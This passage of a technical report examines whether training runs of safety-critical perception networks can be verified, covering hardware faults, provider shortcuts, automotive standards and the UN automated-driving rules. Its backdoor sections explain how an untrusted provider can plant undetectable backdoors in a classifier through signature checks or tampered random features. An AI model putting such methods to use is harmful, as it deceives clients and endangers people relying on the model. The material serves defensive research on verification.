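
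Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, ran a much larger experiment with simulated faults. They worked out from the circuit design of an NVIDIA GPU what errors a defect would cause, then introduced those errors on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of small language models. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a model whose score was within 1% of the fault-free one. The format also affected how the rest went wrong:

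| Format (smaller model) | Crashed | Finished with a changed score |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 41.9% | 0.5% |

A crash is safer than hidden damage, because nobody ships a model from a crashed run. FP8 runs crash most often and almost never produce a model with hidden damage. Some runs with a normal final loss still did worse on later language tests, so a developer who watches only the loss can miss damage.

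Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found a similar mismatch when they corrupted one kind of computation at a time in two small language models. Errors in the step that decides which parts of the input to combine barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest deviation by the end of training. Errors elsewhere made the loss jump more, but later updates mostly repaired the damage.

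Silent data corruption is unlikely to affect the training of a small perception network. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Meta reported six incidents during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, or one known incident per 144,000 GPU-days. Training a detector on eight GPUs for a week uses 56 GPU-days, so at the same rate about one such run in 2,600 would be affected. This estimate counts only incidents that somebody noticed. It also treats the risk as equal across GPUs, but a defective chip stays defective, so a team that keeps renting the same faulty machine could have every run corrupted.

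### Shortcuts by a paid provider

A provider that charges for training can save money by under-training the model, which Srivastava and colleagues give as one reason for a client to worry. If the provider stops a 450,000-step run 45,000 steps early, the client may see little difference in the result, because the loss usually changes slowly by then.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, staged several other shortcuts, including on ResNet-152, an image classifier. They first trained honestly on different GPUs to see how much the gradients vary between chips, and set a tolerance at three times that variation. Then they measured how far each shortcut pushed the gradients beyond it:

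| Shortcut | Average gradient difference, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Leaving out one tenth of each batch | about 1,300 |
| Reusing a gradient from an earlier step | about 8,300 |
| Calculating in FP16 and storing the result as FP32 | about 12,600 |

Anyone who can repeat the training steps can therefore easily tell these shortcuts apart from ordinary hardware differences. The multiples don't show whether the finished network is worse. The average over nine tenths of a batch is still a decent estimate of the full gradient, so if the provider leaves out different images each time, the network may be about as good. But if the provider always leaves out the same images, perhaps because one folder of night scenes loads slowly, the network never learns from them.

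Lower precision can also erase small updates. The FP16 values on either side of 0.5 are about 0.49976 and 0.50049, so a weight of 0.5 that changes by 0.0001 in either direction rounds back to 0.5. A long series of such updates would move the weight in FP32 but leaves it unchanged if the provider keeps the weights in FP16. Saving the finished model as FP32 makes the file look right but does not restore the lost updates.

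### Poisoning and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the classic road-scene example, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network that recognised road signs normally but classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They controlled the whole training run, as a company paid to train a model would.

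Su and colleagues have since shown that a targeted change can barely affect overall accuracy. They trained ResNet-152 for 10,000 steps on a standard set of small photographs, once honestly and once with interference. The attacker chose ten images and, for each, tampered with 100 of the steps to make the network give a particular wrong answer. All ten attempts succeeded. Overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the right answer was among the network's top five guesses just as often as before.

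This attack changed the network's answers for chosen images without using a trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor. Those answers may also have been easy to change. In a related test with 100 images, where the attack again succeeded every time, Su and colleagues had picked images on which the network was already nearly undecided. Making the network miss a clearly visible pedestrian might be much harder. Still, a buyer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject the tampered network, and there are theoretical reasons to think that testing cannot find every backdoor.

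Poisoned images make a run depart from its specification only if the provider or someone else adds them after the specification is final. If someone at a labelling subcontractor alters images before the team finalizes its dataset, the team will fingerprint the altered files and train on them as planned. The model is then compromised even though the run has full integrity.

### Why it is hard to trace an injury to training

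None of these studies was designed to look for injuries caused by faulty training runs, and none found any. The damage they measured was wasted computing, weaker models and misleading scores.

A search for harm in vehicle and device recalls and incident databases could easily miss a training failure. Suppose a car fails to brake for a child. A report that the car "did not detect a pedestrian" would fit missing bounding boxes, an old label file, a resizing bug, a corrupted run, an attack or an ordinary functional insufficiency. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the original images and labels, the exact code, the checkpoints and perhaps the machine itself.

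Some of that evidence disappears quickly. The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied were on temporary loan and were due to be repaired and returned to normal service. Engineers at ByteDance had access to the checkpoint and the cluster, and they still usually identified a bad chip only after ruling out every software explanation. An investigator who arrives a year after training is unlikely to have access to either.

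Proving that a training run departed from its specification would not prove that the departure caused the injury. The investigator would also have to show that a run that followed the specification would have produced a network that detected the child. Even runs that follow the same specification produce networks that perform differently, particularly on pedestrians and rare disorders. A convincing answer would therefore require several new runs with the fault and several without it, all tested on the images from the crash. Few investigators could afford that, so a lack of recalls attributed to training would be weak evidence that such failures do no harm.

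An investigator would have these differences to work with:

| Cause | Intent | Visible symptom | Part of the specification violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong labels | Accident | Often none; the network ignores what annotators skipped | Labels, if the specification includes labelling rules |
| Wrong dataset version | Accident | Usually none; box or image counts may differ | Data or labels |
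| Test images in training | Usually accident | A test score that new images do not bear out | Data, specifically the split |
| Software fault | Accident | Often none; sometimes slow training | Settings or data handling; the named code may be the culprit |
| Silent data corruption | Accident | A crash, a jump in the loss, or nothing | The update rule in the code, which the chip did not carry out correctly |
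| Dropped images or reused gradients | To save money | A faster run with a plausible loss | Data and settings |
| Undeclared lower precision | To save money | A faster run; the file can look as ordered | Numerical precision |
| Fewer steps | To save money | An early finish, if the client can see the clock | Stopping rule |
| Data poisoning | Deliberate | Often none on ordinary tests | Data or labels, unless the poison was there when the team fixed the dataset |
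| Tampering with updates | Deliberate | Wrong answers on chosen images; accuracy almost unchanged | Code |

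## The argument for checking training as well as testing the model

An investigator who arrives after a crash can rarely reconstruct a training run, so anyone who wants evidence about the run has to collect it earlier. That costs money which the maker could spend on more tests instead. The case for spending it on training rests on three premises:

1. A departure from the training specification can make a model dangerous.
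2. Tests of the finished model can miss the danger.
3. Evidence about the training run can reveal the departure at a bearable cost.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that a model whose failure could kill someone needs evidence about its training as well as good test results.

### Whether a departure can do harm

Most departures from the specified training seem to do little damage, which is the main reason to doubt the first premise. Most of Tyagi and colleagues' runs with simulated chip faults ended near the normal score, scattered label errors largely cancel out, and none of the studies of faulty training found an injury.

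But a small average effect can hide a serious effect in a few cases. Su and colleagues' tampering changed the answer on every image they had chosen but hardly affected overall accuracy. That is enough to support a premise about what can happen, but nobody knows how often a departure makes a perception model dangerous. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for departures but doesn't settle how much a maker should spend on it.

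### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the images it will meet in use, and testers draw n images independently from the same conditions. The chance that the model passes on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety analysts use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a model has no failures on 3,000 test images, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%.

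Suppose a fault affects one image in 100,000. The chance that a test of 10,000 images contains no such image is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Testers would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In use, the fault would appear fairly soon. At ten frames a second, SMIRK processes 100,000 frames in less than three hours. A hundred hospitals each running 200 scans a day through a tumour detector would reach 100,000 scans in five days.

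Real tests are usually less informative than this. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 50 drives are much closer to 50 independent tests than to 10,000. Perception models also make mistakes even when they are trained as specified, and these can hide a fault. If a detector normally misses 1% of pedestrians, a test with 10,000 pedestrians will produce about 100 misses, give or take ten by chance. A departure from the specified training that raises the rate to 1.1% adds ten more, which few testers would notice.

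Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing life-critical software statistically would take far too long. Some aircraft functions, for example, are allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With ordinary software, engineers can partly make up for this by reading the code and proving properties of it. But existing proof methods do not scale to large networks, and the National Academies committee concludes that verifying learned components has to rely on testing.

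Good testers don't rely only on random samples. If children appear in ten of 10,000 test images, a network that misses every child loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but a separate set of 300 images of children would expose the problem. Testers can also change the background, add fog, or search for small alterations that flip the answer. These methods are powerful and often take fewer resources than checking a training run. However, they work on faults that somebody has thought of, and an accident in training may affect a category that nobody thought to test. For example, if one corrupted folder held most of the training images taken at dusk on wet roads, a test plan with separate sets for dusk and for rain might contain very few images with both.

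### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Deliberate tampering is harder to catch than an accident, because the attacker can choose a fault that tests are unlikely to hit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a client could always find such a fault with enough effort. In their setting, a client pays an untrusted provider to train a yes-or-no classifier. The provider delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the answer for almost any input by altering that input slightly. This backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

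Their first theorem applies to every training procedure, but only when clients can do nothing more than submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all cryptography assumes this. The provider adds a component to the classifier that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally until someone with the key writes one into an input. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. A client who can read the weights might still notice the extra component, because this construction does not hide it.

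The second theorem holds even if the client has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of network, which uses *random Fourier features*. Such a network calculates many cosines from the input x and adds them up:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest provider draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest provider draws them from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to x then shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, which flips the answer.

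To detect this backdoor, the client would have to tell the two distributions apart. That is at least as hard as finding very short steps between the points of a *lattice*, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers believe no efficient program can do this for every lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a more common building block. This version relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

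In the second theorem, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could verify every step of the run and still accept a backdoored network. Writing the seed or the starting weights into the specification does not help if the provider chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, that the provider prove it drew the numbers properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers jointly.

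These theorems are hard to apply to a pedestrian detector. The network in the second theorem has one hidden layer whose random numbers never change. SMIRK's detector has many layers, all of them trained, and nobody has shown that a backdoor planted this way would survive such training. The attacker also has to control the input quite precisely, which is probably easier with a stored scan than with the view from a moving car. The lattice backdoor may also be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as strong as those the key provides.

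Bogdanov and colleagues then prove a stronger result for some deep networks. In these networks, backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that no program can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Anyone with the backdoor key can make very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. The conditions for this result are restrictive. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values usually are.

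Some defences do not require finding the backdoor. The 2022 paper proposes averaging the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can also corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that the average is wrong too.

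Their alternative is to query the model at random points far from the input. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers on a clock face, where the count starts again after the last number, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right together about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with different values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly. The proofs require the true answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear or polynomial one, and no such rule is known for whether an image shows a pedestrian.

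In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They assume that the trigger is chosen at random and that the attacker must build a backdoor around it. Under this assumption, a defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. No efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, again under cryptographic assumptions. This is discouraging because a large network can imitate any such circuit, but the networks that ordinary training produces may be much simpler.

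The lattice assumption was questioned in late 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice cryptography. The attack works only on some *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic's three companion papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. The 2022 theorem relies on the difficulty of arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands. Researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that even against structured lattices, the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

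### What evidence about the run adds

A tester has to guess which inputs might reveal a fault, but a verifier can repeat a training step and compare the weights bit for bit. This comparison will reveal any departure from the specified training that changed the weights in that step, regardless of which pedestrians or patients it would have affected. Some checks also require little extra computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a set of checks, tested on language models, that added as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training.

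However, Choi and colleagues concede that a check that takes much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because tests also miss small, targeted changes. An altered image in SMIRK's training set would enter ten of roughly 140,000 updates. A verifier who repeats a random 1% of the updates has about a 10% chance of including any of those ten. Tampering on the scale that Su and colleagues used, 100 steps out of 10,000, is easier to catch, because a random 1% sample would include at least one of those steps 63% of the time.

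For a small perception network, the verifier can repeat the whole training run. Repeating SMIRK's run takes about as much computing as the original and no new labels, while a test that could find a fault affecting one image in 100,000 requires 300,000 independent images, each with a checked label. For a very large model, repeating the run may well take more work than testing. The verifier can also detect some departures from the specification without repeating the run. For example, comparing fingerprints exposes a wrong label file in seconds.

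Choi and colleagues suggest that an auditor who knows the training data can also choose better tests. For example, if the records show that a pedestrian detector was trained on images of only 40 wheelchair users, the auditor knows to test it on new photographs of wheelchair users.

None of this helps if the fault was in the dataset before anyone took its fingerprint.

### The case for judging the product

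Many safety engineers would argue for testing the model's behaviour instead of checking its training. A person crossing the road is safe if the car brakes, however the network learned to recognise people. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its developers could have followed their specification perfectly, and a verifier would have approved the run, but the system would still have had trouble with a bear on grass. Testing it on photographs of bears without snow would have quickly exposed the problem.

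Evidence about the process also does not provide a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because there was not enough confidence in the available methods. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought that combining test results with evidence of good practice would support somewhat stronger claims than either source alone, but not claims of extremely high reliability. Verifying the training run therefore can't establish the reliability that 3,000 clean tests leave unproven. It rules out one group of explanations for a failure, but does not remove the network's ordinary insufficiencies.

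This is largely right, so a maker that can afford only one kind of evidence should usually choose tests. But a test score is meaningful only if the test images were kept out of the training set, and nobody can reliably establish that by running the finished network. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore has a reason to ask for evidence about the training data, though not necessarily about every training update.

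Another objection is that a well-designed system shouldn't depend on one network, because a second sensor, a simpler backup detector or a human can catch the network's mistakes, whatever caused them. These backups help less if they tend to fail on the same cases as the network. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss about one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, both miss about one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot simply assume independence even for programs written by separate teams. Two networks trained on the same faulty labels would probably share many more mistakes than such programs do.

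The consequences of a network's error also depend on how the system's parts are arranged. SMIRK brakes only when its radar and its network agree, so the radar prevents some needless braking but doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian. The driver is then the only backup. A tumour detector that gives a second opinion after a radiologist has read the scan has a much better backup, provided the radiologist keeps reading as carefully as before.

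The last objection is that a company that trains its own network on its own computers has no provider to distrust. Its likely problems are accidents, such as an old label folder or a resizing bug, and ordinary quality control can catch many of these. The company can fingerprint its files, keep the logs, have a second engineer review the data-loading code, and occasionally repeat a run. A cryptographic proof would add great expense and mostly confirm what the company could learn from these checks. An outside regulator would still have only the company's word, but regulators accept that on many matters and can inspect the company's records if they have doubts.

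These objections weaken the conclusion without refuting any of the three premises. Evidence about training can reveal a danger, but some dangerous products may not need such evidence, because tests, backups or quality control may reduce the same risk for less money. The conclusion still follows where those alternatives are weak.

### Where the argument is strongest

Outsourced training is the clearest case. The provider has a financial reason to do less than was specified, the client cannot see the computation, and the backdoor theorems were proved for exactly this relationship. Srivastava and colleagues describe a client who notices odd behaviour and has no way to hold the provider to account. If an independent auditor can repeat the run and identify the step at which the provider's weights first diverge, the client has evidence to show a court. This works best when the provider supplies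 only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) warn that verification is considerably harder when the client also relies on the provider's expertise, since the client may then be unable to write or judge the specification.

A similar problem arises when a developer inherits weights, by downloading a network that strangers trained and continuing from there. The developer can verify every later update and still know nothing about the starting point. More training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that a provider can rewrite any network, with a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same answers and further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This exact trick seems unlikely to succeed, because a developer would probably notice weights that never change, but it shows that a few extra epochs are not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. SMIRK was trained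 from scratch, which avoided the problem of inherited weights.

Frequent retraining strengthens the argument. The National Academies committee expects systems in open environments to keep meeting new kinds of objects, and says that developers will need to collect data and retrain in response. Each new run is another chance for an accidental departure from the specification. If each run had a 1% chance of an unnoticed departure, a team that retrained every week would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year. Testing also becomes harder, because each version needs its own results, and developers who consult the same test set every week gradually begin to tune against it. Once automated, checks on the run take about the same effort each time and do not become less reliable through reuse in this way.

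Finally, a maker may want to rely on *tests of an earlier version*. Suppose a regulator approved a tumour detector after a large clinical study, and the maker has since retrained it with 5,000 extra scans. To apply the study's results to the new network, the maker has to argue that it differs from the old one only because of the extra scans. Evidence about both training runs can establish this, but a test of the new network alone cannot. Even then, the maker needs some new tests, because Le and Cao's networks differed greatly in robustness when only the random seed had changed.

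## What automotive standards and rules ask of training

Carmakers work under standards and regulations. Engineers from many companies write *standards* through bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and a company follows them by choice or because a customer insists. Governments enforce *regulations*, and a carmaker cannot sell a car that breaks them. Both draw on long experience with brakes, wiring and hand-written code, so some of the rules that matter most for training were written for other purposes.

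### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and AI

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and rate each one for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and controllability is how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

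Suppose a fault makes a car with a system like SMIRK brake hard for no reason. Severity rates 3 because someone may die, and controllability rates 3 because the driver cannot counteract the braking. If exposure also rates 3, the total is 9, or ASIL C. A fault that makes the car ignore a pedestrian may be just as deadly, but the driver still has a chance to brake. A controllability rating of 2 would therefore lower the total to 8, or ASIL B. The standard recommends stricter methods for higher levels.

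ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies. It applies to systems that have to understand their surroundings, including emergency braking.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI elements such as a trained network. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and builds on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. A pedestrian detector needs all three documents, but some AI systems need fewer. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

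ISO/PAS 8800 is also better suited than the older standards to addressing a faulty training run, such as one in which a storage error erased the labels for children. ISO states that its scope includes systematic errors of AI elements as well as poor outputs, and the document provides a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its sources.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard therefore assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that those targets don't exist for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. If the paper is right, a manufacturer could prove that training followed its specification and still have no agreed error rate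 to judge the network by.

UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 deal with automated driving as a whole. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition came out in 2023, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address but does not set a passing threshold. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

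None of these five documents is law. When one is binding, it is usually because the carmaker's purchase contract requires the supplier to follow it. ISO 26262 also requires customer and supplier to agree in writing who carries out which safety activities and which documents they will exchange. That agreement binds a labelling subcontractor or cloud provider only if the supplier passes its terms on. A court may also treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

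Regulators can refer to a standard too. In China, the prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. GB/T 34590 covers functional safety, and GB/T 43267 covers the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes a proposal to list both as references in the guidance to new UN rules on automated driving. The listing would not make them mandatory, but a manufacturer that used something else would probably have to explain more.

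ISO/PAS 8800 is hard to enforce even when a contract names it. ISO says in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document instead offers principles for building an assurance argument (its term for a safety case) that suits the project. A supplier who agrees to follow it has to argue convincingly that the network is safe, but has a lot of freedom in choosing the evidence about training. The document is also provisional, since ISO must replace or withdraw a publicly available specification (PAS) within six years.

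### Datasets and retraining

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data and takes up about 15 of the 110 pages before the annexes. It divides the life of a dataset into seven activities. The right-hand column gives an illustration of each for a pedestrian detector:

| Activity | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Work out that too few images of children could lead to missed children |
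| Requirements | Demand 5,000 images of children and a box around every visible pedestrian |
| Design | Choose the places, distances and lighting, and decide how to split the images |
| Implementation | Collect the images and label them |
| Verification | Count the children and check a sample of the boxes |
| Validation | Compare the images with the roads where the car will drive |
| Maintenance | Correct labels and add images as roads and vehicles change |

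*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data as one of the main parts of the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle.

Dataset verification could catch many of the most damaging errors, such as missing bounding boxes, and it produces the reference that any later check of training needs. But even when the dataset records are correct, the training script may open an old folder. To detect this, the training program itself has to compute fingerprints of the files it opens, and someone has to compare them with the fingerprints of the verified files.

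Retraining has a short subsection, 14.8.3, in the clause on what makers do after a vehicle is on the road. Its title lists re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Suppose field reports show that a detector misses people with umbrellas. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), an insufficiency like this, found in operation, becomes one of the inputs to the safety requirements. The maker then adds images, retrains, and has to support the assurance argument with new evidence.

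Participants in United Nations discussions have taken a similar position for several years. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA, the international association of carmakers, agreed at a 2022 meeting that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to a vehicle's type approval. According to a more recent document that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, systems in regulated vehicles do not learn on the road, and retraining creates a new version that the maker has to verify, validate and have assessed again.

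This sensible rule treats new weights much like new code. It protects the public even if the training run went wrong, provided the new tests are good enough. But a maker that wants to reuse old test results has to decide for itself how to show that only the umbrella images changed the network.

### Confidence in the training software

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development frameworks, such as PyTorch, and in other tools for building a model. It builds on a method from Part 8 of ISO 26262 that engineers originally applied to tools such as compilers. Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a chip, can introduce errors into a car's software even though they are not installed in the car.

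The method begins with *tool impact*. If a malfunction of the tool could put an error into a safety-related product, or could let one through unnoticed, the impact is TI2. It is TI1 only if the team can argue that there is no such possibility. The team then estimates *tool error detection*, the confidence that something in the development process would prevent or catch the tool's error. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2, and everything else is TD3. The two ratings give a *tool confidence level*, or TCL:

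| Detection | TI1 | TI2 |
|---|---|---|
| TD1 (high) | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TD2 (medium) | TCL1 | TCL2 |
| TD3 (low or unknown) | TCL1 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, TCL3 is the level at which the team has the least reason for confidence in a tool and the most work to do. A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to justify using the tool, and the recommended methods depend on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, the standard most strongly recommends a record of successful use or an evaluation of the tool's development process. At ASIL C or D, it most strongly recommends validating the tool or using one developed under a safety standard.

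A training framework that silently skips one batch in every epoch would miss ten of roughly 140,000 updates in a run the size of SMIRK's. The omission may well be harmless, but the tool impact rating depends on whether an error is possible, and a framework that can skip one batch might skip the same images every time, or many more of them. The rating is therefore TI2. A team that watches only the loss and the final test score would see nothing unusual, so error detection is rated TD3, which puts the framework at TCL3.

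A record of successful use is weak evidence against this kind of fault, because users report only the failures they notice, and a batch that disappears without an error message goes unreported. *TTrace* reproduced such faults in libraries that many developers use. Validation is stronger evidence, but it covers only a particular version and configuration, and training frameworks change often. Hardly any of these frameworks are developed under a process that follows a safety standard.

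Improving detection is probably easier. A small separate program can count the completed updates and compare the total with the number the specification implies, about 13,900 per epoch for SMIRK. Counting batches as they leave the data loader would not reveal batches that the framework discards afterwards. Comparing a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step is more reliable, because a skipped update leaves the weights unchanged. With a check like this, the team could reasonably argue for TD1, at least for skipped batches, and bring the framework down to TCL1 for that fault. It would need other checks for wrong labels or a broken gradient.

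ISO 26262 also accepts redundancy in tasks or tools as a way to detect errors, so a team could claim credit for repeating part of the training run. The repeat needs a different framework, because the same one may skip the same batch again. But different software rounds differently, so the weights will match only within a tolerance, and the effect of one skipped batch can easily fall within it. On Nguyen and colleagues' error measure, missing one of 50 equal-sized updates gives an error of about 1/50, or 0.02, if all the updates point the same way, and about 1/√50, or 0.14, if their directions are unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues' tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so many of them would be too loose to detect the skipped batch.

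Training software skips some updates deliberately. In FP16 training, PyTorch's gradient scaler skips any update whose gradient has overflowed, normally without a warning. A verifier who counts updates would need a log of these skips to distinguish them from faults, as with the updates that OPEN-1B's rule skipped.

A defective GPU in a data centre is harder to place within ISO 26262. The standard's detailed methods for random hardware failures concern the electronics in the vehicle. The training machine is part of the environment in which the tool runs, so a wrong result from a faulty chip seems to fit best under the tool method. An engineer who thinks of the tool only as software could easily overlook hardware faults.

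### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. It voted separately under two treaties because the large car markets do not all belong to the same one. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the treaties differ. The 1958 agreement includes the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and its regulations bind the countries that apply them. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, China and Canada, and produces templates that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

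The text therefore exists in two versions. The template, now Global Technical Regulation No. 26, was proposed in document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulation under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Both apply to systems that can do all of the driving under stated conditions (level 3 and above). A pedestrian braking system like SMIRK falls outside them because a person is still driving. The same detector would come under the new rules if a carmaker built it into a driverless taxi.

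The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it sets no single performance threshold. Instead, the maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The main requirements are these:

- **Safety management system.** The maker needs audited procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, says that the obligations extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers.
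- **Safety case.** The maker submits claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Credible testing.** Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker has to show that its test environments are trustworthy. A late proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have makers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.
- **In-service monitoring.** Makers report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.
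- **Data recording.** The vehicle stores safety-relevant data about automated driving.

An auditor of the safety management system could ask how a company controls its training data, and a safety case for a driverless taxi would be weak if it did not address this. The recorded data can help an investigator establish whether the automated system was driving before a crash, but not which labels the network learned from.

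The law firm Bennett Jones reports that the framework assumes vehicles do no onboard learning that changes how they drive. This makes verification easier because all training happens before a release and each release has fixed weights. The firm's list of requirements includes nothing about training data or how a maker should conduct a training run.

UN working groups are still discussing how vehicle regulations should apply to AI, including its training. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a Japanese status update on end-to-end driving, in which one network handles most or all of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. The update covers five topics, including training data and retraining. The governments and companies consulted generally thought that Regulation 185 already applies to such systems, but Japan has not ruled out amending it. A separate UN group on AI has sorted the risks by stage,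 including training and data management. Its draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), suggests that existing rules may need to be reviewed for how they handle AI testing and updates. Any change is some way off, as GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

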